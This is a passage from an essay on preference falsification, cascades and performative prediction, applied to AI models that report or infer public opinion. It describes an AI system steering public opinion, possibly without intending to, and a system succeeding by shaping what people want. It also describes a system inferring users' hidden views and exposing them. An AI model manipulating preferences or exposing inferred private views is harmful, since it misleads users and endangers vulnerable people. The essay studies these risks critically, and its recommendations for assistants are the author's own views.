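An outdated model can have the opposite effect, preventing a cascade without arguing for anything. The cascade began when a scandal lowered the visible share to 75 percent, below the tipping point of 79. But if an assistant keeps reporting that 90 percent favor A, and people again average that figure with the visible share, they perceive 82.5 percent. That is above the tipping point, so the visible share climbs back to 90.

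Real people may react less mechanically, but this kind of information does change behavior, as Bursztyn and colleagues found when they told Saudi men how many others supported women working. A poll of preferences was often enough to overturn a norm in the laboratory societies described earlier. Such information can also discourage action. *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, a working paper on Hong Kong's democracy movement, notes that people who expect a large turnout may leave the protesting to others.

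Economists have long debated whether a forecast can be correct if it alters what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain an answer from the 1950s. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ. The forecast comes true if

ŷ = R(ŷ)

At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous and both forecast and outcome lie between 0 and 1. The graph of R then runs from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

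Cascades make R jump. In one of Kuran's examples, opposition falls to zero if people expect it to be below 50 percent and rises to 80 percent if they expect more. If everyone believes the published forecast, a forecast of either 0 or 80 percent will come true. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other, yet the choice decides whether the government faces mass opposition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting a model to the world as it is, from steering, which means changing the world to make it easier to predict. A company whose assistant answers questions about public opinion could steer that opinion without intending to.

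In other cases, no single published probability can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example about epidemics that also applies to uprisings. Suppose the government sends troops whenever the published probability of an uprising exceeds 50 percent. The troops always prevent the uprising, which would otherwise be certain to happen. A forecast above 50 percent then makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast makes it 100 percent.

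The paper proposes forecasting the outcome separately for each possible government response. In this case, it would forecast an uprising if the government doesn't send troops and no uprising if it does. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government decides. The method fails if the forecast also reaches the public and changes what people expect of one another, because the outcome then depends on more than the government's response. It would also give a repressive government the advice it wanted, that sending troops would prevent an uprising.

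Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find predictions that are right on average, even when R jumps, if they can choose among forecasts at random. In the example with troops, they could publish 50 percent half the time and 50.1 percent the other half. Uprisings would then follow half of the forecasts, but every forecast would be about 50 points off. Perdomo also shows that such predictions can be right on average while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Finding them takes repeated trials, and a society may go through a particular cascade only once.

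### Which preferences a system should follow

Better measurement of people's preferences would not settle how an assistant should act on them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences exist at several layers, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. It adds that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences might succeed by shaping what people want.

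The argument for following private preferences is that behavior shaped by social pressure is a poor guide to what is good for people. An assistant trained on how Saudi couples behaved in public would have treated a wife's job search as unwelcome, although most of the young husbands privately supported women working. An assistant trained on East German ballots would have recommended the ruling party. Both assistants would have added to the pressure that kept people quiet.

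But people sometimes hide views for good reasons. Before the 2016 election, some Americans gave up money rather than be seen supporting an anti-immigration group. In the 2012 study of sexuality, participants concealed both hostility to gay managers and their own same-sex experiences. Someone who hides a prejudice may fear criticism, or may think acting on the prejudice would be wrong. Other people can also question and answer preferences that are expressed publicly, and a norm against expressing contempt protects the people who would face it.

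One might hope for a neutral rule. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system's doing nothing. Their versions are a person's possible states of mind, but a developer could apply the same test to private and public preferences:

| Which preferences the system follows | Saudi couples | Donation to the anti-immigration group |
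|---|---|---|
| Private | Helps wives look for work | Supports the donation |
| Public | Does not help | Does not support it |
| Only those on which both agree | Does not help | Does not support it |

Following private preferences gives the humane result in the first case, while following public preferences does so in the second. Requiring the two to agree avoids the harm in the second case but leaves the Saudi wives' situation unchanged. Carroll and colleagues concede that their rule often permits only inaction, and inaction is not neutral when fear sustains the status quo.

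In both cases people say yes in private and no in public, so no rule based on that pattern alone can separate them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics describes a different story. The Saudi case and the donation differ in who is harmed. The wives wanted work or could decline it, whereas immigrants had no say in a donation against them. A developer who relies on this difference is making a moral judgment and should say so.

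A third option is reflective judgment, or what people would endorse if they were better informed and had time to think. Its best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition," one of the eight targets Carroll and colleagues compare. Reflective judgment could explain why a concealed prejudice should count for less than a concealed wish to let one's wife work, if people would give up the prejudice after meeting those it concerns. But some people might keep their prejudices. Nobody can observe the result of ideal reflection, so developers would have to decide what people should be told and when they have thought enough, and could easily mistake their own opinions for everyone's considered ones. Even real reflection is hard to recognize. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone do not show whether people have clarified their principles or grown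 tired.

These options suit different decisions. When a choice mainly affects the user, an assistant has strong reason to follow the user's private preference, provided the user has chosen to reveal it. When the choice affects others, their interests limit what the user's preferences can justify, whether private or stated. On contested public questions, an assistant can describe the disagreement and its own uncertainty about what people privately think, without treating the majority of either stated or private views as an instruction.

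### Acting on views that people hide

An assistant that guesses users' hidden views will often be wrong about individuals. Suppose that 5 percent of users hide a certain opinion, and a classifier is right 90 percent of the time both for them and for everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 who hide the opinion, but it also flags 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of the people it flags are not hiding it.

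An assistant can be right about one of a person's opinions but infer too much from it. For example, if it inferred a whole set of liberal opinions from a Saudi man's approval of women working, it might misrepresent his views on family life, a topic on which *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found a different pattern of answers.

Correct guesses about what people hide can do the most damage. An assistant on a shared computer could expose a gay teenager to a hostile family by changing what it recommends. Employers and police may be able to obtain stored inferences. Estimates for groups are safer than those for individuals, but only if the groups are large. A report that eight members of a ten-person team secretly oppose their manager puts the whole team under suspicion, and a map of hidden dissent by district shows a government where to look for dissenters. For most purposes, an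 assistant doesn't need to guess. It can make confidential help easy to find and wait for users to say what they want.

People can also easily misuse inferred opinion to claim a silent majority that doesn't exist. A campaigner could have presented the gap in the Russian list experiments as proof of massive hidden opposition to Putin. That error would have been hard to spot without the placebo lists. Such claims can become impossible to refute if supporters treat every denial as further evidence of fear.

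A false claim about people's private preferences can even change public behavior enough to make the claim look true. Suppose that 60 percent of people sincerely prefer A and the pressure follows the same formula as before, so that about 99 percent choose A in public. Someone then announces that only 20 percent privately support A, and people average this figure with the public support they see. Public support for A falls to about 8 percent, although nobody's private preference has changed. If people later stop believing the announcement, public support does not recover, because those who still prefer A now see almost nobody else choosing it.
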